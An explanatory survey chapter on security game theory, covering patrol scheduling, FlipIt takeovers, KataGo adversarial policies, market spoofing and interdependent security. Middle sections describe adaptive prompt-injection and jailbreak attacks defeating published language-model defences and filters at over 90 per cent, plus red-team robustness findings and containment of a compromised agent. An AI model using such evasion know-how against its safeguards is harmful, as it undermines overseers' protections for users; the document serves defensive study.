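Some attackers don't study the defence before striking. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) argues that the Stackelberg solution fits only attackers who carry out surveillance, and that Nash equilibrium suits the rest better. A defender may not know which kind of attacker to expect.

Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the defender often doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. If any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it in either case. The result applies to security games in which covering a target always helps the defender, so it doesn't apply to the supplier example, where checking costs money.

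It can also fail when an attacker hits several targets at once. In Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments, the two kinds of strategy almost always matched when the attacker could hit only one target, but often differed when the attacker could hit more. This matters for AI agents because an attacker can send the same malicious text to hundreds of them.

### When the payoffs are wrong

The defender also has to estimate what each target is worth. In the example with targets worth 10 and 4, the 71 per cent mix limits the expected loss to 2.86 whatever the attacker wants, because the expected loss is the same for both targets. But if the true loss from the second target is 8, an attacker can cause an expected loss of 5.71, while the best mix for the true values would have limited it to 4.44.

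A defender can reduce the expected loss below 2.86 by guessing what the attacker wants, but a wrong guess can raise it. Suppose the defender believes that the attacker values the first target at 10 and the second at only 1. Guarding the first target 90 per cent of the time should still draw the attacker there, for an expected loss of 1. If the attacker actually values the second target at 4, the attacker will choose the second target instead, and the expected loss will be 3.6.

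Taylor and colleagues tested how sensitive ARMOR was to such errors. Multiplying all the defender's losses from successful attacks by four barely changed the schedules. This was a mild test, because it did not change the targets' relative importance. They warn that other changes to the payoffs could change the schedule arbitrarily. In a more informative test, they varied the mix of two types of attacker with different payoffs, and ARMOR beat uniform randomisation throughout.

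### When the attacker makes mistakes

A perfectly rational attacker always chooses the target with the highest expected gain, but people are less consistent. PROTECT instead uses a quantal response model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. The chance of hitting a target is proportional to

e^(λ × the expected gain from hitting it)

where e is about 2.718 and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better target. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker becomes fully rational. For example, if the guard protects the first target 80 per cent of the time, the attacker expects to gain 2 from the first target and 3.2 from the second. A rational attacker always hits the second. With a λ of 1, the attacker hits it 77 per cent of the time.

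A defender can exploit the mistakes. If λ is 0.25, guarding the first target 85 per cent of the time lowers the expected loss from 2.86 to 2.67. But if the attacker is fully rational, the expected loss rises to 3.4.

An and colleagues judged λ values between 0.5 and 4 plausible for Boston and chose 1.5. In simulations, the resulting patrols did better over that range than patrols designed for a rational attacker, and their advantage grew when the simulated crews departed from the schedule. However, the simulated attackers followed the quantal response formula, so these results don't show that real attackers do. An automated attacker that can try thousands of options may also make fewer mistakes than the people in the experiments that support the model.

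### Takeovers that the defender can't see

Airport police would know if somebody attacked a terminal, but an account's owner may not notice for months that the password was stolen. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this as a game in which two players compete to control one resource, such as an agent's account. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which has a cost. For example, the attacker can steal the password, or the defender can reset it. Players find out who was in control only when they make a move. A player's benefit is the share of time they spend in control, minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

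Suppose a reset is worthwhile for the defender only if it gains at least one day of control, and a takeover is worthwhile for the attacker only if it gains at least four. If the defender resets every 10 days and the attacker doesn't know when, the attacker does best by attacking about every nine days. If the defender resets every seven days instead, a takeover lasts only 3.5 days on average before the next reset, so the attacker gives up because this is less than the four days needed.

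An attacker who learns when the last reset happened is more dangerous, because they can strike just after each one. The table shows the results when the attacker responds as well as possible.

| Defender's resets | Does the attacker learn when the last reset was? | Attacker's share of the time | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days | No | 55% | 0.35 |
| Every 7 days | No | 0% | 0.86 |
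| Every 7 days | Yes | Nearly 100% | −0.14 |
| At random, every 7 days on average | Yes | 44% | 0.41 |
| Every 3 days | Yes | 0% | 0.67 |

In the fourth row, a reset is equally likely at every moment, so knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker cannot then do better than attacking at regular intervals. In the last row, even a perfectly timed takeover lasts only three days, so the attacker gives up. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender should try to make resets easy enough to do often.

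FlipIt assumes that every reset removes the attacker completely. That would be wrong for the file-sharing assistants described earlier, because an old file could reinfect them. Van Dijk and colleagues analysed only defenders whose timing doesn't depend on what they observe, and described the case where both sides adapt as the most challenging.

### Fixed defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models usually move first, publishing a defence that attackers can then study. A defender who always guards the first target, and tests only with attacks on that target, will measure a loss of zero, even though a real attacker would attack the second target and cause a loss of 4. Tests that reuse old attacks on a new defence can underestimate the loss in the same way.

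*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

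A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two defences that changed the wording of the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 per cent. Adaptive attacks also got past three of four filters that screened for malicious text more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

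Keeping a defence secret seems to help only a little. One defence relied partly on a hidden test. Attackers succeeded 76 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about it, and 95 per cent of the time when they had full knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively beat the defence every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

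Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and deliberately didn't study how much effort it took to break each defence. They say filters can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers. We also can't use their figures to rank the defences, because they tested them on different tasks. None of the 12 defences used ordinary software to keep untrusted data away from an agent's planner, as CaMeL does, so we can learn little about that approach from these results.

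Fixed benchmarks are weaker evidence of security when attackers can adapt to the defence. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the earlier test of CaMeL, but that doesn't show how it would do against people who had tuned their attacks to it. Training a model only on known attacks isn't enough to protect it. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on attacks gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new ones as the model learned.

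### Security games for AI agents

Several papers from 2026 apply Stackelberg games to AI, but none has a field record comparable to that of ARMOR or PAWS. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to decide which training data to audit, where to send reviewers and which model to use for each task. Its co-author Milind Tambe also worked on ARMOR, PROTECT and PAWS. The paper offers proposals and open problems, and its evidence that security games work comes from patrols rather than AI.

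The two-target example shows how the reviewing proposal would work. Suppose a missed failure does 10 units of harm in medicine and 4 in coding, and a reviewer can cover only one field each week. If an attacker knows how often each field is reviewed but not which one is covered that week, the reviewer should cover medicine in 71 per cent of weeks, chosen at random. As with the two memory stores, the best plan against accidents is different. If accidents are equally likely in both fields, the reviewer should always cover medicine. Kim, Choo and colleagues suggest that the adversary in the game can also represent worst-case accidents, which makes the plan more cautious but can waste reviewers' time.

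They argue that it is conservative to assume attackers know the audit policy, because a policy that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against a partly informed one. People whose work feeds into training may learn which samples or contributors tend to get rechecked, even if they never see the whole policy.

Other papers apply Stackelberg games to narrower problems. *VCAO* (2026) uses one to direct AI agents that search operating systems for security flaws. Counting the flaws they find would test the search but, like counting snares, wouldn't show how many attacks the search prevented. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* uses one to model containment. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) lists earlier work that applies them to jailbreak prevention.

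The clearest result comes from *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026), which considers a defender who chooses a safe set for a system and an attacker who responds. The paper proves that a limited number of linear programs solve this game exactly, but the solution is only as good as the description of the system and the attacker.

Targets may be harder to describe for AI agents than for airports. Kim, Choo and colleagues note that many tasks for language models have several connected steps, which don't fit easily into a list of separate targets. In the earlier payroll example, a guard on either agent would stop the leak, so giving each agent its own value and guarding it in proportion to that value could waste half the effort.

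## Security against opponents that learn

The patrol games in the previous section were small enough to list every target and its value. Defending a computer network or trading in a market involves far too many possible strategies to list, so players usually learn by practice, and their developers judge them by average results. A player with excellent average results can still be insecure, because an attacker looks for a single strategy that beats it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that held the top spot on the public ladder of Generals.io, a strategy game, over a two-month deployment. That ranking reflects only its results against the opponents it happened to meet.

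### Exploitability

Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. Always playing rock would break even against this player and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so paper is the best response. The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which a best-responding opponent's average gain exceeds the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so this strategy's exploitability is 0.1.

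The same player can look strong, winning an average of 0.08 per round against nine opponents who always play scissors and one who always plays paper. But an attacker would always play paper, like the tenth opponent.

Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but it only breaks even against everyone, including the nine who always play scissors. Playing rock more often would beat those nine, but it would also give an opponent who plays paper more to gain. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that tries to learn from past hands how to exploit weak opponents while staying robust against equilibrium play. The tests used two very small forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc.

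Published exploitability figures aren't always comparable. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) uses NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players use the 40-30-30 mix, each player's exploitability is 0.1, but NashConv is 0.2.

In a large game nobody can compute the best response exactly, so researchers train an attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because winning proves that a weakness exists, but losing may just mean that the attacker was badly trained.

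### Self-play and the double-oracle method

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, adjusts towards the moves that did better, and repeats this with the improved copy, so it always has an opponent of its own strength. But a rock-paper-scissors player that always switches to the best response to its latest version keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors. If it instead responds to the average of all its past versions, that average approaches playing each move a third of the time. George Brown proposed this procedure in 1951, and it converges in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. In practice, programs that learn by self-play only approximate it.

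The double-oracle method, from 2003, adds strategies to a small game until its solution also solves the full game. An "oracle" is a procedure that finds a best response.

1. Give each player a short list of strategies.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game in which players can use only those lists.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, searching all the strategies in the full game.
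4. If a best response does better than the current equilibrium, add it to that player's list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In the earlier game with one guard and targets worth 10, 4 and 2, the lists start with "guard the first target" and "attack the first target". The attacker's best response is to attack the second target, so that goes on the attacker's list. The defender's best response to that is to guard the second target, which goes on the defender's list. With two strategies each, the solution is the 71 per cent mix from before, with an expected loss of 2.86. Attacking the third target would gain only 2 and guarding it would not help the defender, so the method stops without adding the third target to either list. In a large game, leaving out strategies like these can save most of the computation.

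If the game is finite and zero-sum and the best responses are exact, the method always stops at an equilibrium, because each round either adds a new strategy or ends the search. In the worst case, it adds every strategy in the game before it stops. The best responses also give bounds on the value of the game, which show how far the search still has to go. In the first round, guarding the first target loses at most 4 and attacking it gains at least 0, so the value lies between 0 and 4.

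If the attacker's oracle had missed the second target, it would have found the third one instead. The defender would then have divided the guard's time between the first and third targets, and the method would have stopped and reported an expected loss of 1.67. But a real attacker could hit the unguarded second target and cause a loss of 4. Approximate responses are acceptable if we know how far they can fall short of the best response. If each is within 0.01 of the best, neither player can gain much more than 0.01 by switching strategies once the method stops. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually gives no such guarantee.

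### When payoffs come from simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses a simulator to estimate the payoffs of a game. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes it as a toolkit for situations that are too complicated to write down as a game but can be simulated. The analyst picks some strategies, runs the simulator on every combination of them, and solves the game defined by the resulting payoff table.

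Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) automate the choice of strategies. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes the procedure, in which the computer trains a new strategy for each player against the current solution, simulates the strategy combinations missing from the payoff table, solves the table again, and repeats. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) notes that PSRO is the double-oracle method with learned responses if the solution at each step is a Nash equilibrium.

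The estimates contain sampling error as well as the error from imperfect responses. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the paper player's edge is 0.1 per round, but the standard error after 100 rounds is about 0.08, so an edge of that size could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 0.008 takes 10,000 rounds. With 20 strategies on each side there are 400 combinations, so estimating all of them that accurately would take four million simulated rounds.

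*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how close these methods get to an equilibrium in practice. It froze the strategies that several methods had learned for a two-player game, then trained a new opponent against each one. Strategies from PSRO and from league training, which also keeps a population of opponents, were generally harder to exploit than one from single-player training. But every strategy eventually lost more than half its games to the opponent trained against it, so none was close to an equilibrium.

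### Beating superhuman Go programs

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular player. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by self-play. The attackers could alter what their victims saw only by moving their own bodies. In a game where the attacker had to stop the victim from crossing a line, it won by collapsing in odd positions that made the victim stumble. These victims were worse than humans at their tasks, so a lack of skill might explain their weakness.

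Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Researchers analysing real-world games had earlier argued that rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players get better, which was a reason to expect KataGo to be robust.

The researchers had an attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained the attacker only on its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but could not see inside the network. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game early by passing, while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the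 attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained a new attacker, which found a different attack. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

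Human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beat KataGo, and KataGo, which plays at a superhuman level, beat professionals, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. People could also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without a computer to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would normally beat anyone.

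### Training the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By the following May, the original attacker had lost all 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training against the patched program, and it won 47 per cent of games when that program examined 4,096 positions per move.

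Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued practice on attack positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender against each other in turn. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which works mainly by combining local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did against these defences.

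| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

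The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. The attacker from the last round did much better when the defender searched many positions, but training it took 26 per cent as much computing as training its victim.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but each defence failed against slightly different rings of stones, which human players find no harder to handle. In *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a discussion of the results, one reader suspected that some of the new attacks exploited a separate weakness. KataGo's developer replied that the fourth-row attack and the attack on the transformer were still attacks on rings.

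Training on enough attacks might remove the weakness, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or using PSRO to discover them during training. They also suggest defences that update while the attacker is still learning, but these would raise the problem, described earlier, of an opponent who shapes what the defender learns.

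Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had partial success with a network that alternates the two designs. Their paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reports that the network lowered the probability of a successful ring attack from 70 to 24 per cent. They measured this on 24 games recorded against an existing attacker, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

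The same thing has happened outside games, with programs that correct errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training such a program on attacks cut successful attacks at its weakest point by 96 per cent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

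### What has changed since

These win rates don't apply to the KataGo of late 2026, because its main training run switched to transformer networks in August and September, according to the project's website. The new networks are stronger, but the 2024 tests showed that using a transformer does not by itself remove the weakness. The site's ratings don't show whether the new networks still have it, because the ratings come from games against a variety of KataGo networks, chosen to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, rather than against attackers trained to beat the newest one.

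A human has also beaten KataGo recently, apparently by playing well. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a July match that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won 2–1 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and secured territory. He needed that head start to win with ordinary Go, whereas someone using the ring attack in 2022 could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

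Newer research suggests that the problem extends beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested players trained with five learning algorithms in seven environments, mostly poker, against an attacker who could remove some of their available moves. All were vulnerable. In a family of poker games, removals chosen by the attacker did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones when the game had 50 states and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. More training did not help the victims recover. This attacker is more powerful than an ordinary opponent, who cannot delete moves, and is closer to a saboteur who disables some of a network defender's tools.

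Developers now train language models against learning attackers too. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker that writes prompts and a defender that answers them. One adaptive attack not used in training succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time against the original model and 7.2 per cent against the trained defender. Another attack's success rate fell only from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. The training had concentrated on attacks in readable language, which the second attack doesn't need. The defender improved, but these figures are lower limits on its exploitability, like the win rates in Go.

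An improvement in robustness can also disappear in the next version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness to adaptive attacks rose from one model to the next, then fell below its original level in a minor update. The updated model refused fewer requests overall, which explained part of the fall, but robustness to persuasion was still lower after the researchers accounted for this.

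### Spoofing in simulated markets

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. Suppose a share trades around $100 and a spoofer wants to sell. The spoofer places large orders to buy at $98, just below the best genuine bid. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $101. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the fake orders.

Spoofing works only on traders who learn from the order book, the list of open orders. In 2017 Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman used empirical game-theoretic analysis to study whether traders would keep learning from it. Their simulated traders could ignore the order book or use it to predict prices. Without a spoofer, traders who used it generally earned more, and most equilibria included such traders. When Wang and Wellman added a spoofer and solved the game again, fewer traders used the order book and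 the market as a whole generally did worse. But in most of the markets tested, some traders kept using it because the information was still useful, so spoofing remained possible.

Solving the game again makes the study more informative than an ordinary simulation. If the traders had kept their old strategies, the study would have measured the damage to traders who never notice that someone is deceiving them.

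In 2020 Wang and Wellman studied how spoofers might evade detectors. They trained one program to disguise a spoofer's orders as those of a market maker, a trader who routinely offers both to buy and to sell, and another to tell the two apart. They used a market simulator to measure whether the disguised orders still moved prices. The disguised orders looked quite different from the original spoofing, so a detector that had seen only the original might miss them. Training detectors on such examples could help, and a spoofer who has to behave more like an honest trader may also do less harm. But the orders came from a simulator, so we can't infer how many real spoofers the detector would catch.

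### Learned defence of computer networks

The CAGE Challenges are contests in which programs defend a simulated computer network. In the second, a "blue" defender protected the network from a "red" attacker. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) compared the entries and found that hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a controller chooses between several specialised defenders, did best. The defenders' strategies varied with the attacker they faced.

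That is useful in a contest where the attackers follow scripts and entrants can practise against them. A real intruder might use a script that none of the specialists has seen, or imitate one of the scripted attackers to trigger the wrong specialist. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) aims for the best possible defender against a fixed attacker. Even that defender may be easy to exploit, just as always playing rock is the best strategy against someone who always plays scissors but loses to paper.

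The same difficulty arises when a defender has to decide whether an intrusion is happening. Suppose an alarm goes off in 20 per cent of quiet minutes and 60 per cent of minutes during a known kind of attack. An alarm then triples the odds that an attack is under way, and a minute without one halves them. Ten typical minutes of the attack bring six alarms and raise the odds about 46-fold. Now suppose the attacker slows down, so that alarms go off in only 30 per cent of minutes. Ten typical minutes then bring three alarms, and the odds fall to about a fifth of what they were, so the defender becomes increasingly confident that nothing is wrong while the attack continues.

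Researchers have tried training defenders against attackers that also learn. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the treatment of intrusion detection as a two-player game back to at least 2005, and describe a 2022 study by Stymne that used a form of self-play to learn when to respond to an intrusion. Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler took a similar approach in 2023. They trained a defender in a fast simulator that used statistics from an emulated network, in which real software runs on virtual machines, and then tested the learned strategy on that network.

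The strategy remained effective on the emulated network, which is better evidence than a simulator score. But the network had no employees who would complain when the defender blocked them, and its attackers could use only the techniques the researchers had programmed. The results therefore suggest that a strategy learned in a simulator can transfer to a realistic copy of a small network, but they don't establish that a learned defender would work on a company's live network against an intruder who was studying it.

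Tests with language-model agents can let both sides change the software itself. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), agents attacked and repaired software over 576 rounds, and the attacker could read each repair before trying to bypass it. A defender won only if the repaired program could still be built, resisted attack and worked as intended. An attacker's win could therefore mean either a successful exploit or a botched repair. Security assessments based on such results need to count the two separately, because better testing would catch a botched repair but not necessarily a new exploit.

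### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game, so a defender can use any of them without knowing which equilibrium the attacker is playing. This can fail when there are more players or their interests partly coincide. Suppose two guards protect a front door and a back door. There are two equilibria in which each guard takes a different door. If each guard correctly computes an equilibrium but they pick different ones, both could end up at the front door and leave the back door open, which is not an equilibrium.

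A Nash equilibrium also only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone. Behzadan and Munir discuss games in which agents choose their links to other agents, and show that a network can be stable by one standard but not by another. For example, suppose a link needs the consent of both sides. A network with no links is then a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can gain by acting alone. But two agents who would both benefit from a link can still upset the equilibrium by agreeing to connect. An attacker who controls two agents can make such a joint move, so a Nash equilibrium may not be secure against that attacker.

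### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Computers can solve a two-player zero-sum game quickly relative to the size of its payoff table, but the table may be too large to handle. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. If the players' interests only partly conflict, finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even when the table is a manageable size. In 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and then Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed that this problem is as hard as any in a class called PPAD. Nobody knows a fast method for the hardest problems in that class.

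In 2015 Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein argued that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium close to the best one for the players as a group. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The 2015 conclusion may still be true, but the argument for it relied on a false assumption. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein obtained a similar result for finding any approximate equilibrium, using a separate and still unproved hypothesis about the complexity class PPAD.

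The PPAD result itself doesn't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and neither do the hardness results mentioned earlier for security games with many types of attacker.

### Strategies missing from the model

A faster algorithm would not help against strategies the model leaves out. If an analyst simulates 20 attacks and finds the best defence against any mixture of them, that defence may still fail against a 21st. Banning early passing made KataGo completely safe from the first attacker but left it vulnerable to the ring attack.

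Adding each new attack to the list of known attacks helps only until the attacker finds another. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts prompt injections to the defence in place, makes this point about programs that detect malicious text. A developer can retrain the detector on the injections that got through, but the benchmark then searches for wording that the new detector misses.

The defences that held up best in those tests, CaMeL (described earlier) and ROPE, both restrict where an agent can get the values it passes to its tools. If an agent can take a payment address only from the user's own records, an attacker who controls a web page can't supply one. The developer doesn't have to predict how an attacker will word the page, but does have to know in advance which sources each tool should trust.

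## When each owner's security depends on the others

An agent has to trust some sources that belong to other companies, whose security its owner can't control. In an interdependent security problem, each owner decides whether to pay for its own protection, but its risk also depends on what the other owners decide. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) introduced the idea using the example of airlines, nearly all of which screened the bags they checked in but not those transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 came from Malta in a bag that nobody inspected when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

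The players here are all defenders, unlike in the patrol games, where a defender played against an attacker. The basic model treats attacks as a fixed risk, like fire.

### Two companies

Suppose two companies have agents that exchange messages. A breach costs a company 1,000, and a second breach adds nothing because the damage is already done. An unprotected company suffers a direct breach with probability 0.2 and infects the other company with probability 0.1. Protection costs 190 and stops direct breaches, but not infections from the other company. The table shows one company's expected cost.

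| | Other company protects | Other company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 190 | 290 |
| Don't protect | 200 | 280 |

If the other company protects, protection prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth buying. If the other company doesn't, the expected loss without protection is

0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 280

The 0.8 is the chance that the company escapes a direct breach, since an infection does further harm only in that case. Protection lowers the expected loss from 280 to 100, a saving of 180, which is less than protection costs.

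Each company should therefore do whatever the other does, and the game has two Nash equilibria. Each company pays 190 if both protect and loses an average of 280 if neither does. Neither company gains by leaving the worse equilibrium on its own, because protecting alone would raise its expected cost to 290.

If protection costs less than 180, each company buys it regardless of what the other does. If it costs between 200 and 280, neither company buys it regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both bought it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring each company about the other's intentions wouldn't solve it.

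More companies make the problem worse. If ten companies can all infect one another at the same rate, protection is worth only about 77 to a company when none of the others has it. With 50 companies, it is worth about 1. In both cases, it is still worth 200 when all the others have it.

### Tipping and free riding

In the two-company example, persuading either company to protect is enough, because the other will then follow. This is called tipping. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three airlines, where a bomb again costs 1,000. Two of the airlines have a direct risk of 0.1, and screening would cost each of them 85. The third is much more likely to pass a bomb on to another airline. While it doesn't screen, screening is worth at most 75 to each of the other two. Once it does, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, so both follow. If screening cost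 one of them 97, that airline would wait until the other had followed, when screening would be worth 100. Heal and Kunreuther call such a sequence a cascade.

If each unprotected company is equally likely to infect any of the others, efforts to persuade companies to protect themselves should start with those that pose the greatest total risk to the rest. *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) also shows that the smallest group that can tip the others into doing the same is the cheapest to persuade.

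One owner's protection can instead weaken another's incentive to invest in security when their efforts are substitutes. Suppose two companies share a software tool, and each can scan its updates. The tool is safe if at least one scan works. A safe tool is worth 100 to each company, and a scan that works with probability x costs 100x². A company on its own would choose x = 1/2. But if the other company's scan works with probability y, the best choice is (1 − y)/2, because a second scan helps only when the first fails. In equilibrium both choose 1/3, and the tool is safe 56 per cent of the time. Both would be better off if they each chose 1/2, and the tool would be safe 75 per cent of the time. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) derives the general formula for this kind of free riding.

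Tipping doesn't work here. If a regulator makes one company choose 1/2, the other cuts its own effort to 1/4.

Free riding by one owner can also make others spend too much. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) describes a hub linked to four outer members, with an attack that starts at a random member. In one equilibrium, the hub buys little protection and the outer members buy complete protection. The total cost would be more than a quarter lower if the hub bought complete protection and the outer members bought little. The average number of infections would rise from 0.16 to 0.64, but the savings on protection would outweigh the added losses.

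### Fines, liability, insurance and entry rules

In the two-company example, a fine of just over 10 for going unprotected makes protection worthwhile whatever the other company does, so neither company ends up paying it. A subsidy of the same size also works, but somebody has to fund it. Because of tipping, subsidising one company would be enough.

Liability makes companies pay for the infections they cause. An unprotected company would face up to 100 in expected damages on top of its direct losses of 200, so protection at 190 would always be worthwhile. Liability would also solve the prisoner's dilemma that arises at a price of 240. But someone has to prove where each breach came from, and this can be slow. The Lockerbie investigators needed months of forensic work to trace one bag. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the cost of settling such disputes seems to favour leaving each party with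 its own losses, except in clear cases of negligence.

Ordinary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because each insurer pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them. If the other company is unprotected, protection reduces an insurer's expected payout by only 180, so the insurer won't offer a discount that covers the cost of 190. A single insurer covering both companies could offer each a larger discount and require both to protect themselves. Insurance can also make matters worse if the insurer can't check what its customers do, since a company that expects full compensation has little reason to protect itself.

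Entry rules exclude owners that don't meet a security standard. For example, an airline association could require members to screen their bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. Such a rule reduces the members' risk and gives outsiders a commercial reason to comply. For the rule to work, the association must be able to check compliance and keep excluded owners from returning under a new name. Agents can easily return this way if their identities aren't verified.

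### Attackers who choose their targets

A fixed risk is a reasonable assumption for fire, but attackers can look for the weakest owner. Heal and Kunreuther argue that this targeting should make tipping easier. Each company that protects itself makes the others more likely targets, which gives them more reason to protect themselves too. Their argument assumes that the total risk of infection still falls as more companies protect themselves.

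*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds an attacker who can strike one owner at a time. Then no set of fixed choices is stable. If every owner pays for protection, the attacker stays away, so the owners stop paying and the attacker returns.

Suppose protection costs 60 and an attack costs the attacker 30. An attack on an unprotected company does an average of 300 in damage, 200 to that company and 100 to the other. In equilibrium, each company protects with probability 0.9, so the attacker gains an average of 0.1 × 300 = 30 from an attack, which equals its cost. The attacker strikes each company with probability 0.3, so protection saves a company an average of 0.3 × 200 = 60, which also equals its cost. Because there is only one attack, a company can't suffer both a direct breach and an infection, so the other company's failure to protect no longer makes protection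 less valuable, and tipping disappears. Companies that could infect more others are more attractive targets, so they protect more often even though they care only about themselves.

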